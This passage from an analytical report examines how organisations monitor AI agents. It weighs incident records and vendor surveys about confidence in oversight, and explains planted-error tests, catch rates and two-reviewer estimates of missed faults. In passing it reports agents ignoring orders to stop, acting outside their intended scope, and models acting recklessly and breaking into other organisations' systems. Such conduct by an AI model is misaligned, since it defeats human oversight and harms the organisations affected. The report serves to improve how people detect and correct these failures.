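The two studies collected different kinds of faults, which is why this figure seems to conflict with the 83% of users who noticed file damage immediately. A missing folder is easy to see, while a system that gives slightly wrong answers can continue unnoticed for months. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a typical fault lasts.

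The share of reports that involve actual harm also depends on the collection. It is 54% in the study of file damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events involving agents. Of the 336 in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) led to actual harm. Neither percentage is the chance that the next mistake by an organisation's own agent will do damage.

Even incidents that do become public are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues drew on two large public databases of AI incidents. One had 20 entries with the word "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Six is 30% of the first database's 20. If the second database contains 30% of all such incidents, its 16 entries imply a total of

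20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53.

The two databases together list 30 incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. This estimate assumes that the databases find incidents independently, but both rely heavily on news reports, which would make the true total higher. The total would be lower if the true overlap is larger, which may be the case if the same incident has "agent" in its title in only one database. The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of entering either database.

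Many incident reports omit the facts needed to judge oversight. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found that reports rarely made clear whether an agent needed approval or was running in the background. They could reliably distinguish only between incidents in which a person took part in each step and those in which the agent worked alone between contacts with a person. They found all 12 of their failure types in both groups, so involving a person at every step doesn't rule out any of them.

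Early reports can also be wrong about causes. In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

A company's internal incident records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on publicity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so automated monitoring missed many problems or noticed them later than people did. But internal records still omit incidents that neither people nor software noticed.

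Incident reports are most useful for learning how oversight fails. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can ignore an order to stop, or that evidence of an intrusion can stay in a company's logs for months. A company can then check whether it has the same weakness, for instance by trying to stop its own agent from a phone. But it can't use these reports to estimate how often its reviewers miss a fault, because the reports leave out the faults that reviewers caught and those that nobody found.

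## What surveys show about organisations' confidence in their monitoring

In several surveys from 2026, most respondents said they were confident that they could see and control their agents, but they also reported gaps that seem to contradict this. The companies that paid for the surveys usually conclude that organisations overestimate their control. Most of these companies sell software that they say will close the gaps.

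To test that conclusion properly, researchers would have to compare what an organisation believes about its monitoring with how well the monitoring works. The surveys only compare two answers from the same people, which can reveal a contradiction but not how many agents or faults went unnoticed.

### High visibility and unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January and published the results in April. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Although 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, 82% had discovered at least one agent in the past year that they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so several times.

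The Paypers reports that the same people gave both answers. If everyone answered both questions, the share who were highly confident and had also found an unknown agent is at least

68% + 82% − 100% = 50%.

The figure could be as high as 68% if every confident respondent had found one. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) calls this a mismatch between perception and reality.

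But the overlap doesn't show whether confident respondents were worse informed than the others. The table gives the two extremes that fit the published totals.

| | If 50% gave both answers | If 68% gave both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident respondents who had found unknown agents | 74% | 100% |
| Other respondents who had found unknown agents | 100% | 44% |

If the overlap is 50%, the confident respondents were less likely than everyone else to have had a surprise, so their confidence would have some basis. If it is 68%, they were more than twice as likely to have had one. The Alliance could settle this by publishing, from its existing data, how many people gave each combination of answers.

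### Why finding an unknown agent can be a good sign

A company has to look for unknown agents to find them. Suppose two companies each have 100 agents, including 20 that employees set up without telling the IT department. One company searches its systems and finds 18 of the 20. The other never looks. Only the company that searched would count towards the 82%, although it knows of 98 of its agents and the other knows of 80.

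The two questions also cover different periods. Respondents rated their visibility at the time of the survey, but reported discoveries from the past year. A company that found 18 agents in March and added them to its list could honestly report high visibility the following January.

For a company with many agents, a single discovery is also weak evidence of poor monitoring. If each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of being missing from the official list, the chance that at least one is missing is

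1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

So a company that lists 99% of its agents would still probably miss at least one. With 20 agents, the chance of that falls to 18%. Figures in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) imply that about 60% of the large companies in another survey had 20 or fewer. For a company with 20 agents to have an 82% chance of missing at least one, its list would have to omit about 8% of them.

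Even a few unknown agents can matter. If a sales manager connects an AI assistant to the accounting system through a plugin, a clerk who carefully approves every payment by the official invoice agent will never see the payments this assistant makes. The Alliance therefore distinguishes between knowing enough about agents to run them day to day and knowing enough to be sure that controls reach all of them. Someone could reasonably claim "high visibility" while meaning only that they know enough for daily work.

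The headline of the Alliance's press release, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, overstates the survey answers, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown. The survey doesn't show how many agents remain undiscovered, or at how many companies.

Respondents were much less confident about retiring agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's full report of the survey, says that only 21% had a formal process for shutting down agents they no longer needed, and only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. These figures are close, which suggests that respondents did not overestimate all of their controls.

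### Confidence about agents' access

The other widely quoted pair of answers comes from Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, released in August 2026. Cequence sells products that control what agents can do. It hired Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, to survey 202 IT and security leaders at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents.

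Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 33% gave agents "least-privilege" access, which covers only what the task requires. For example, an invoice agent with this access could read the invoice mailbox and enter payments, but couldn't open the payroll. TechInformed confirms that both figures come from the same sample, so at least 61% of the leaders were confident without limiting access this way.

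That figure depends heavily on what counts as confidence and as a gap. In SecureWorld's full results, the 94% consists of 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". Among those without least-privilege access, the largest group (38.1% of all respondents) gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically. About 28% had weaker arrangements. They rarely or never reviewed access, gave agents all the permissions of the person who set them up, or had no consistent process.

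| Who counts as confident | Who counts as having a gap | Smallest possible share in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat confident (94%) | Everyone without least-privilege access (67%) | 61% |
| Very confident only (48.5%) | Everyone without least-privilege access (67%) | 16% |
| Very or somewhat confident (94%) | Only those with the weaker arrangements (28%) | 22% |
| Very confident only (48.5%) | Only those with the weaker arrangements (28%) | 0% |

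A company that reviews its agents' access every month may have reasonable grounds for being "somewhat confident" that they don't have too much. TechInformed adds that the access question was about new agents, so a later review might have removed permissions they didn't need.

At least 22% of respondents expressed confidence despite having the weaker arrangements, and their confidence is harder to defend. When an agent automatically receives all the permissions of the employee who created it, those permissions would match what it needs only by chance. This is the firmest evidence of misplaced confidence in either survey, but it concerns about a fifth of respondents, not the 61% that the headline figures imply.

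Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, told SecureWorld that this kind of confidence usually comes from having a policy and a process that people follow, even where no technical control enforces them. This would explain how a conscientious manager could be wrong, because the manager knows that staff agreed to the rules but doesn't know what the agents can access.

The survey also found that 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep up with changes in agents, while 67.8% said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. At least about 60% must have said both. EMA takes the delays and stoppages as a sign that governance arrives late, but reviews are partly meant to stop unsafe agents before launch, so the two answers conflict less than they seem to.

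Similarly, 65% of respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, though 36% of all respondents said they had caught the problem before it did damage. Just over a third knew of no such action, which could mean that their controls were excellent or that they couldn't tell when an agent exceeded its scope. The second explanation is plausible because 46% of all respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days.

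### Whether confident organisations have fewer incidents

If confidence reflects good monitoring, confident organisations should have fewer incidents than others. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) offers some evidence on this. AvePoint, which sells software for governing data and agents, commissioned a survey of 750 people in finance, healthcare and government who were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes.

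About half of respondents (50.5%) were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, and 72% of this group had experienced an AI-related unauthorised access incident in the past year. Another 32.1% were "extremely confident", and 62% of them had had such an incident. AvePoint suggests that confidence may be a sign of risk.

News reports set these figures beside a much higher one. Sivesind (2026), in *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, also mentions that 88.4% of organisations had at least one security incident involving agents. The figures count different things, so the rates of 62% and 72% for confident organisations don't show that they do better than average.

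The 88.4% covers seven kinds of event, which AvePoint lists in an article about the report. They include manipulation by malicious documents and poor logging that made an investigation harder. A similar figure for generative AI, 89.5%, includes cases where assistants produced inaccurate content. The 72% and 62% cover only unauthorised access.

We can work out roughly how common unauthorised access was among all respondents. The two confident groups together contribute

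0.505 × 72% + 0.321 × 62% ≈ 56%.

The overall rate was between 56% and 74%, depending on how many of the other 17% of respondents had an incident.

AvePoint's suggestion that confidence is a warning sign depends on the incident rate among those less confident respondents, which it doesn't give. A rate of 40% would support the suggestion, while a rate of 90% would make confidence mildly reassuring. Of the two groups AvePoint does report, the more confident one had fewer incidents. In a random sample of this size, a ten-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

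Even that gap is hard to interpret, since an organisation that doesn't look for incidents will report fewer of them and may feel more confident as a result. AvePoint also doesn't specify which events respondents counted. Only 4.1% said an unauthorised party had gained access to their generative AI tools, so the 72% and 62% must include other events, such as employees seeing files they shouldn't.

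AvePoint's survey also found that 76.5% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could detect unsanctioned agents, while 21.1% didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned tools to build them. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they add up to less than 100%. The respondents who didn't know may all have been among those who were less confident.

### Executives and the people who run the systems

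Confidence also varies with seniority. For *The State of AI Risk Management for IT leaders* (2026), the security company Heimdal used the online polling service Pollfish to survey 1,000 IT professionals in May 2026, half of them in the UK and half in the US. In the US, 29% of executives were "very confident" that AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of mid-level practitioners. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

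There is some reason to expect such a gap, since problems can look less serious to people higher up an organisation, as Vaughan found at NASA. But practitioners could also be too pessimistic, because they deal with every fault and may give little thought to work that goes smoothly.

Heimdal describes the gap as a divide "inside the same organizations", but it surveyed individuals and doesn't report matching executives with practitioners at the same company. If the executives tended to work at smaller firms with fewer AI tools, both groups could be right about their own employers. The question was also about AI risk in general, including employees pasting confidential text into a chatbot. Most executives weren't very confident, even in the US.

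UK teams with full visibility into AI use were about twice as likely to name data leakage as a top concern as teams with no visibility (56% compared with 27%). Seeing what employees upload may have alarmed the teams with full visibility, or teams that were already worried may have bought better monitoring. If seeing more does cause concern, a company that improves its monitoring could become less confident even though it has better control.

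Comparisons between separate surveys are less useful. Dataiku (2026), which sells a platform for building and governing AI, contrasts results from two. In one, 94% of chief executives said they were comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic decision. In the other, 34% of data leaders were confident that their agents' decisions could pass a basic audit. A chief executive could be comfortable making that disclosure while expecting the agents to fail an audit.

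In an earlier survey of more than 800 data leaders, also for Dataiku (2025), 73% said that senior executives underestimated how hard it is to make AI reliable before launch. This is the data leaders' opinion of what executives believe, and nobody asked the executives at the same companies.

### Organisations that admit they can't see everything

Many organisations say their monitoring is incomplete. The Harris Poll surveyed 600 chief information officers at large companies for Dataiku (2026) between 11 December 2025 and 7 January 2026. Only 25% said they had full, real-time visibility of all their agents in production, although 87% said agents were already part of critical operations.

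*UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports a UK figure of 23%, or about 17 of the 75 people in the UK sample. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 33%, so the result doesn't show that British companies are behind the rest.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for a report it published in January 2026. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's idea of maturity includes clear rules about which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and a full record of each agent's actions. A company could have two of these and still lack a mature model, so companies outside the 21% may still supervise their agents.

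In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 47% of 306 security executives were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation. Okta sells software that manages the identities and access of people and agents.

These results look inconsistent with the 68% who reported high visibility to the Cloud Security Alliance, but the questions set different standards.

| Survey | What respondents said they had | Share |
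|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | Strong confidence that they could detect unsanctioned agents | 76.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | High confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% |
| Cequence and EMA | An automated, central list of agents | 53% |
| Okta | Confidence that they could identify all agents | 47% |
| Dataiku | Full, real-time visibility of all agents in production | 25% |
| Deloitte | A mature governance model for agents | 21% |

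The samples differ too, so wording may not explain the whole range. But a question that includes the word "all" is much harder to answer yes to. The same security manager could truthfully claim high visibility in one survey and deny full, real-time visibility in another. Much of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from reading "high" as "complete".

Organisations also doubt the agents themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. The figure comes from a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services.

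Such doubts don't always stop companies from giving agents more freedom. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, more than half said their AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. But 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

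VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern at 157 enterprises. Half had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. Only one in 20 fully trusted automated tests, yet two-thirds either let agents change live systems based on those tests alone or were working towards it.

These companies don't seem to be overestimating their tests. They may think the savings are worth the risk, or fear falling behind competitors. Better information would help a company that wrongly believes its monitoring is strong, but one that knows its monitoring is weak and uses agents anyway needs a different remedy.

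### Sponsors, samples and vague questions

Monitoring vendors benefit when readers believe that other companies' monitoring is poor. Token Security (2026), for example, promotes the Alliance's survey under the heading "The Confidence Gap No One Is Talking About". A sponsor can choose the questions and which results to put in the headline, though this doesn't make the answers false.

Some figures also change meaning between the survey question and the summary. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% of EMA's respondents had an automated list of agents, 18% kept one by hand, and 28.2% had only partial visibility. In its report, EMA combines the last two groups and says 47% can't reliably list their agents. But a list kept by hand can be reliable, for example at a company with five agents.

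Cequence's release also states that 31% of agent pilots have been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, the survey asked respondents what had happened to *most* of their pilots that never reached production. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents describing their unsuccessful pilots, and the share of all pilots could be very different.

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. It reports that 47% of agents at large US and UK firms are not actively monitored, and estimates that 1.5 million out of 3 million are "at risk of going rogue", although 47% would be 1.4 million. Lack of monitoring doesn't make an agent go rogue, but it does make problems harder to notice. The 47% could also be too low, because respondents can't count unmonitored agents they don't know about.

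The surveys count different things as incidents. In Gravitee's survey, 88% had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving agents in the past year, which would include suspicions that turned out to be wrong. In the Alliance's survey, 65% reported an incident, and all of them reported some material effect on the business. In EMA's survey, 65% reported an agent acting out of scope, but most of those said they had stopped it before it caused harm. The Alliance's respondents presumably didn't count harmless near misses as incidents. The two 65% figures match by coincidence, so they don't corroborate each other.

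Respondents also have interests that could bias their answers. In Dataiku's survey, 74% of chief information officers said their job would be at risk if AI didn't bring measurable gains within two years. An officer in that position might play down problems with a system they chose, while a security manager who wants a larger budget might exaggerate them. Anonymity would reduce both temptations, but even honest respondents may judge their own work too favourably.

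None of the samples is clearly representative of organisations that use agents. In EMA's survey, for example, 91% of respondents worked in technology, and 71% were at organisations headquartered in North America. An accounts department that uses an agent might rate the agent's supervision differently from the technology department that installed it.

Results from self-selected readers can also change sharply from one month to the next. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys about letting agents change live systems without human review. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

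So many large companies are unlikely to have changed their plans within a month. The surveys had different respondents, and the share who made final decisions about buying AI rose from 44% to 53%. That rise doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also dropped among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the August decision-makers may have worked at more cautious companies than the July ones. To detect a real change, VentureBeat would need to survey the same companies each time or draw random samples.

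The percentages also depend on which respondents are counted. Of all 140 respondents in August, 27% already allowed such changes and 20% were working towards them, a total of 47%. Excluding the 16% who had no autonomous agents raises the total to 56%. VentureBeat's earlier figure of two-thirds could therefore come from the same July survey as the 75%, but be based on a different group of companies.

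### How far the surveys support the claim of overestimation

Some organisations are clearly more confident than their practices justify. For example, some felt confident about agents' access but had no consistent way of setting it. Organisations are also probably not much better at judging their oversight than individual reviewers, who in experiments stayed confident about work in which they had missed a defect. But it is harder to conclude that organisations *generally* overestimate their monitoring, because many say they can't see all their agents, and the surveys don't show that confident organisations do worse than others.

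Professional bodies have less to gain from alarming results, but their surveys cover other subjects. ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information systems, found that a third of European organisations didn't know whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. The Internal Audit Foundation (2026) and the software company AuditBoard surveyed more than 370 audit leaders in North America, and only four in ten thought their teams were adequately prepared to detect or respond to AI-enabled fraud. Both results concern outsiders using AI against a company, so they don't show how well the company supervises its own agents.

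All of these surveys come from software vendors, consultancies, publishers or professional bodies. None of them measured actual monitoring, for example by comparing a respondent's list of agents with those found by searching the company's systems, or by checking how many known faults the company's reviewers caught.

Without such a measurement, even an impressive survey answer is little guide to how many faults get through. Respondents to a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, said that a person verifies 69% of agents' decisions. In the experiments with approval prompts, people caught between 14% and 76% of faults. At those rates, reviewing 69% of decisions would catch between about 10% and 52% of all faults, if faults are equally common in the decisions people verify and those they don't. Organisations at either end of that range could truthfully give the same survey answer.

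## How organisations can measure whether their monitoring works

An organisation can measure its monitoring by giving its reviewers work that contains known faults and counting how many they find. Most dashboards report other figures, which are easier to collect but also easier to misread.

### What the usual measures show

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
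|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of agents or actions that monitoring reaches | The total omits unknown agents, and a stored log counts even if nobody reads it | Leave agents off the list |
| Approval or override rate | How often reviewers accept or change what an agent proposes | They may be rejecting the wrong actions | Reject a few harmless actions each day |
| Review time | Whether a reviewer had time to read the item | A slow reviewer may be distracted | Leave the window open |
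| Number of alerts | How much work the monitoring creates | Alerts rise if the agent gets worse, but also if it simply does more | Change the alert threshold |
| Time to detection | How long the known faults lasted | It leaves out faults that nobody found | Stop looking for old faults |
| Catch rate | The share of known faults that reviewers identify | It depends on the choice of faults and ignores false alarms | Test with obvious faults, or reject nearly everything |

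The approval rate is especially ambiguous. The 97% rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could come from careful or careless reviewers, and even people who reject actions at random could match it. Suppose that two teams each review 1,000 actions, 30 of which are faulty, and that each team rejects 30. The first team rejects exactly the 30 faulty actions. The second picks 30 at random, so it can expect to catch

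30 × (30 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9 faulty actions.

Both teams approve 97% of actions, but the second lets about 29 faulty actions through, blocks about 29 sound ones, and has a 40% chance of catching no faults. If a manager thought 97% was too high and demanded more rejections, the second team could comply by rejecting more actions at random.

Time to detection is misleading for a different reason. An organisation can time only the faults it finds. Suppose a company finds eight faults after one day each, and its yearly audit finds two more that had lasted 100 days each. The average is 20.8 days. If the company cancels the audit, the average falls to one day, although its monitoring has got worse.

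Coverage depends on what counts as monitoring. Anthropic had complete logs of its models breaking into other organisations' systems, but nobody searched the logs for months. A company would learn more by separately reporting the share of actions it logs, the share that software scans, and the share that a person reads.

These cheaper measures are better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight. A doctor can't study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average time that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal. But a reviewer who takes two minutes might be reading closely or doing something else.

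### Running a planted-error test

Suppose that an accounts department wants to use planted errors to test a clerk who approves payments proposed by an invoice agent.

The department first chooses the faults. Its past mistakes, near misses and complaints from suppliers are good sources. The set might include duplicate invoices, altered bank details and amounts in the wrong currency, with some easy to spot and others hard. Someone outside the clerk's team should choose them, because a manager whose results depend on the score has a reason to pick obvious ones. The department should also check whether the clerk's screen contains enough information to reveal each fault. If it doesn't, the department should improve the screen, because retraining the clerk won't help.

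Next, the department hides the faults in normal work. It could copy a real invoice from last year, change one detail, and put the payment in the queue at an ordinary time of day. The clerk should know that tests happen, but not when. Planted faults should be rare, since people find more faults when they expect them. Airports that test their baggage screeners this way typically insert fake threats into 1% to 4% of bags.

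The test must not cause the harm it imitates. The payment system needs to recognise a planted payment by a marker that the clerk can't see, and block it even if the clerk approves it. Anthropic used a simpler method in its experiment with 1,053 testers, where the dangerous command appeared only on the screen. The department should also keep planted payments out of its accounts and out of the agent's memory. When the clerk flags one, the system should immediately reveal the test so that the clerk doesn't phone the supplier about a fake invoice.

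Finally, the department scores both catches and false alarms. Suppose the clerk reviews 20,000 payments over 100 working days, including 200 with planted errors. The clerk rejects 120 of those 200, along with 500 other payments. A colleague investigates the 500 and finds that 30 were faulty and 470 were sound.

The catch rate is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%. If the clerk is equally good at spotting real faults, the 30 the clerk found are 60% of the total, so there were about 50 real faults and the clerk approved about 20 of them. That leaves about 19,750 sound payments, so the false-alarm rate is 470 ÷ 19,750 = 2.4%. The two rates give a d′ of about 2.2, which means the clerk distinguishes faulty payments from sound ones well but still misses 40% of the faulty ones.

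The department should also record what happened after each catch. A clerk who marks a payment as suspicious hasn't stopped it if the agent resubmits it the next day and it goes through.

### What airports have learned

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of testing people with artificial signals to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar or inspect industrial products. Airports now routinely test screeners this way with a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if the bag looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial.

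Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job. The UK also regulates testing with artificial images for cabin baggage. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the UK programme for more than 20 years and reviews the quality of the images for the authorities.

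The tests can reveal changes that a supervisor would struggle to see. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on. The EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. An accounts department could likewise plant errors to find out how long a clerk can review payments before needing a break.

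Scores for individual screeners are harder to interpret. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend pooling enough results per person, using a large set of images that represents the real threats, and accounting for each image's difficulty. A knife is harder to recognise from an unusual angle or behind other objects, so a screener who happens to get several such images may score badly without being less skilled.

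The images don't always look real, either. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a representative sample. The screeners saw visual artefacts in 24% of the images, an unrealistic scenario in 26%, and at least one of these problems in 34%. If artefacts give a test away, the catch rate will be too high. Screeners may even learn to search for artefacts instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful because the other two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

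Covert tests send someone through the checkpoint with a hidden mock weapon instead of using artificial images. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 tests. The catch rate was about 4%, but with only 70 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5% and 12%. The government kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the teams used methods that ordinary attackers would think of.

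A covert test checks the scanners, physical searches and procedures, while an inserted image tests only the person at the screen. An accounts department needs both kinds of test. Planting payments in the clerk's queue won't show whether another agent is paying suppliers without using the queue. To check for that, the department could create a fake supplier, email an invoice from it, and see whether the payment reaches a person.

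### How many planted errors are enough

A small test gives a very uncertain catch rate. If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true catch rate about 95% of the time. The last column of the table uses each interval to estimate how many real faults reviewers may have missed after finding 30, assuming that real and planted faults are equally hard to spot.

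| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Real faults missed, if reviewers found 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 8 to 48 |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | 15 to 27 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% | 0 to 6 |

With 20 planted errors, the department can't tell whether its reviewers miss a fifth of faults or three-fifths. Even if they catch all 20, they could still be missing one fault in six. With 200, the estimate is precise enough for most decisions, such as whether to add a second reviewer.

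Dividing the results into smaller groups makes them less certain still. If the 200 errors are split into five kinds, with 40 of each, a catch rate of 60% for one kind has an interval of about 45% to 74%. Rankings of individuals are even less reliable. Suppose ten clerks each have a 60% chance of catching any planted error. After 20 errors each, the top clerk will typically have caught about 15 and the bottom one about 9, so a manager who rewarded the first and retrained the second would be responding to chance.

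Detecting a change also takes many planted errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a clerk's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, the department would need to plant about 390 errors before the fall and 390 after it. At two a day, each set would take more than nine months. Testing ten clerks at once, each at that rate, would reduce this to about four weeks, but would measure only the team's average catch rate.

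### Objections to planted errors

The most obvious objection is cost. If each check costs €2 in clerk time and each realistic error costs €15 to prepare, a test with 200 errors costs €3,400. That may be reasonable for a department that makes 100,000 payments a year and loses €50,000 to errors. It makes less sense for one that handles 20 payments a week, where planting errors in 1% of payments would give only about ten results a year.

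A small department could instead ask its clerk to review a batch of old payments in one sitting, but this would probably overstate how many errors the clerk catches day to day. The radiologists in the mammography study missed far fewer cancers in a special session than in normal work. A batch test is still useful for finding kinds of error that the clerk misses even when looking for them.

Reviewers may also resent the tests, particularly if they discover them by accident. An employer can reduce this problem by announcing the programme in advance, explaining how it will use the results, and reporting only team averages. Many misses will have causes that the clerk can't control, such as a screen that hides the account number. Fixing these first would show that the tests aren't just meant to catch people out. Airports hold individuals to a minimum score, so planted errors can work even when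 people face personal consequences for their results. But if a bonus depends on the score, clerks have a reason to reject too many payments or warn each other about tests.

A more fundamental problem is that planted faults may differ from real ones. The department can check this by asking a few experienced clerks to pick out the planted faults from a mixture of planted and real ones. If they do much better than chance, the planted faults should be made more realistic. But people can only plant kinds of fault they have thought of. The catch rate applies only to the kinds in the test, so a clerk who scores 95% could still miss a new kind of fraud.

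Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted invoice comes from a supplier whose name the clerk doesn't recognise, the clerk may start checking only those. The department can vary the planted errors and compare catch rates for new and familiar kinds. A much higher rate for familiar kinds would suggest that the clerk has learned what the tests look like.

Some learning is desirable, because the feedback helps reviewers find real faults of the same kinds. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which tends to raise the catch rate. If 0.1% of payments are faulty and the department plants errors in another 1%, the clerk sees 11 times as many faults as before. The measured rate may therefore be accurate only while the tests continue. This is a good reason to run them permanently, as airports do, rather than assume that a high score from one month will last.

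A clerk might also dismiss a real fraud as a test. The simplest protection is to have the clerk follow the same procedure for both, rejecting every suspicious payment before learning whether it was planted.

### Estimating missed faults with two reviewers

A department can also estimate how many faults it has missed without planting any. Two people independently review the same payments, then compare their lists. Suppose that the clerk finds 20 faults, a colleague finds 15, and 10 of these are on both lists. The colleague found half of the clerk's 20 faults. If the colleague also finds half of all faults, then 15 is half of the total:

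20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The calculation assumes that the colleague is as likely to find a fault the clerk missed as one the clerk found. If both tend to miss the same faults, the estimate will be too low. Suppose another 20 payments went to altered bank accounts, and the approval screen doesn't show account numbers. Neither person can find these faults, so their lists and the estimate of 30 don't change. But the true total is now 50, and they have missed 25 faults instead of five.

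The same thing happens in a milder form when some faults are easier to see than others, because both people find the easy ones and their lists overlap more. Anthropic's experiment provides a check, because all 1,053 of its planted commands were dangerous. Treating the testers and the automated reviewer as two reviewers gives an estimate of 937 × 143 ÷ 137 ≈ 978 dangerous commands, which would mean that the two together missed 35, but they actually missed 110.

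The estimate can also be too high. If the clerk concentrates on domestic suppliers and the colleague on foreign ones, few faults will appear on both lists, even if together they have found nearly all of them. False alarms can also raise the estimate if nobody removes them from the lists first.

A department can reduce shared blind spots by giving the two reviewers different evidence. One might start from the approval screen and the other from the bank statement, where an altered account number would be visible. The second reviewer can be automated, but if it uses the same model as the agent, it may miss the same things. Even with these precautions, it is safer to read the result as "at least five missed" than as "five missed".

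### How much review an agent needs

Once an organisation knows how good its reviewers are, it can work out how much of an agent's work they need to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this and demonstrate it with 16 AI systems that audited patients' medical records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence in each answer.

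Answers above a confidence threshold would go through automatically, and a clinician would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. Their target was 76% reliability. A system met the target only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence bound on its test reliability was at least 76%. The table shows five of the 16 systems.

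| AI system | Accuracy without review | Share sent to a person | Reliability with review | Lowest reviewer success rate that would meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76% |

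Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the researchers' criterion sent every answer to a person. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its average was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%.

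The results depend on the researchers' untested assumption that reviewers get 90% of the cases they receive right. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate in the second half of the cases as in the first, we estimate that about 46% of the answers it sent to a person were already right. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about four in five of the wrong answers they received without making any of the right ones wrong.

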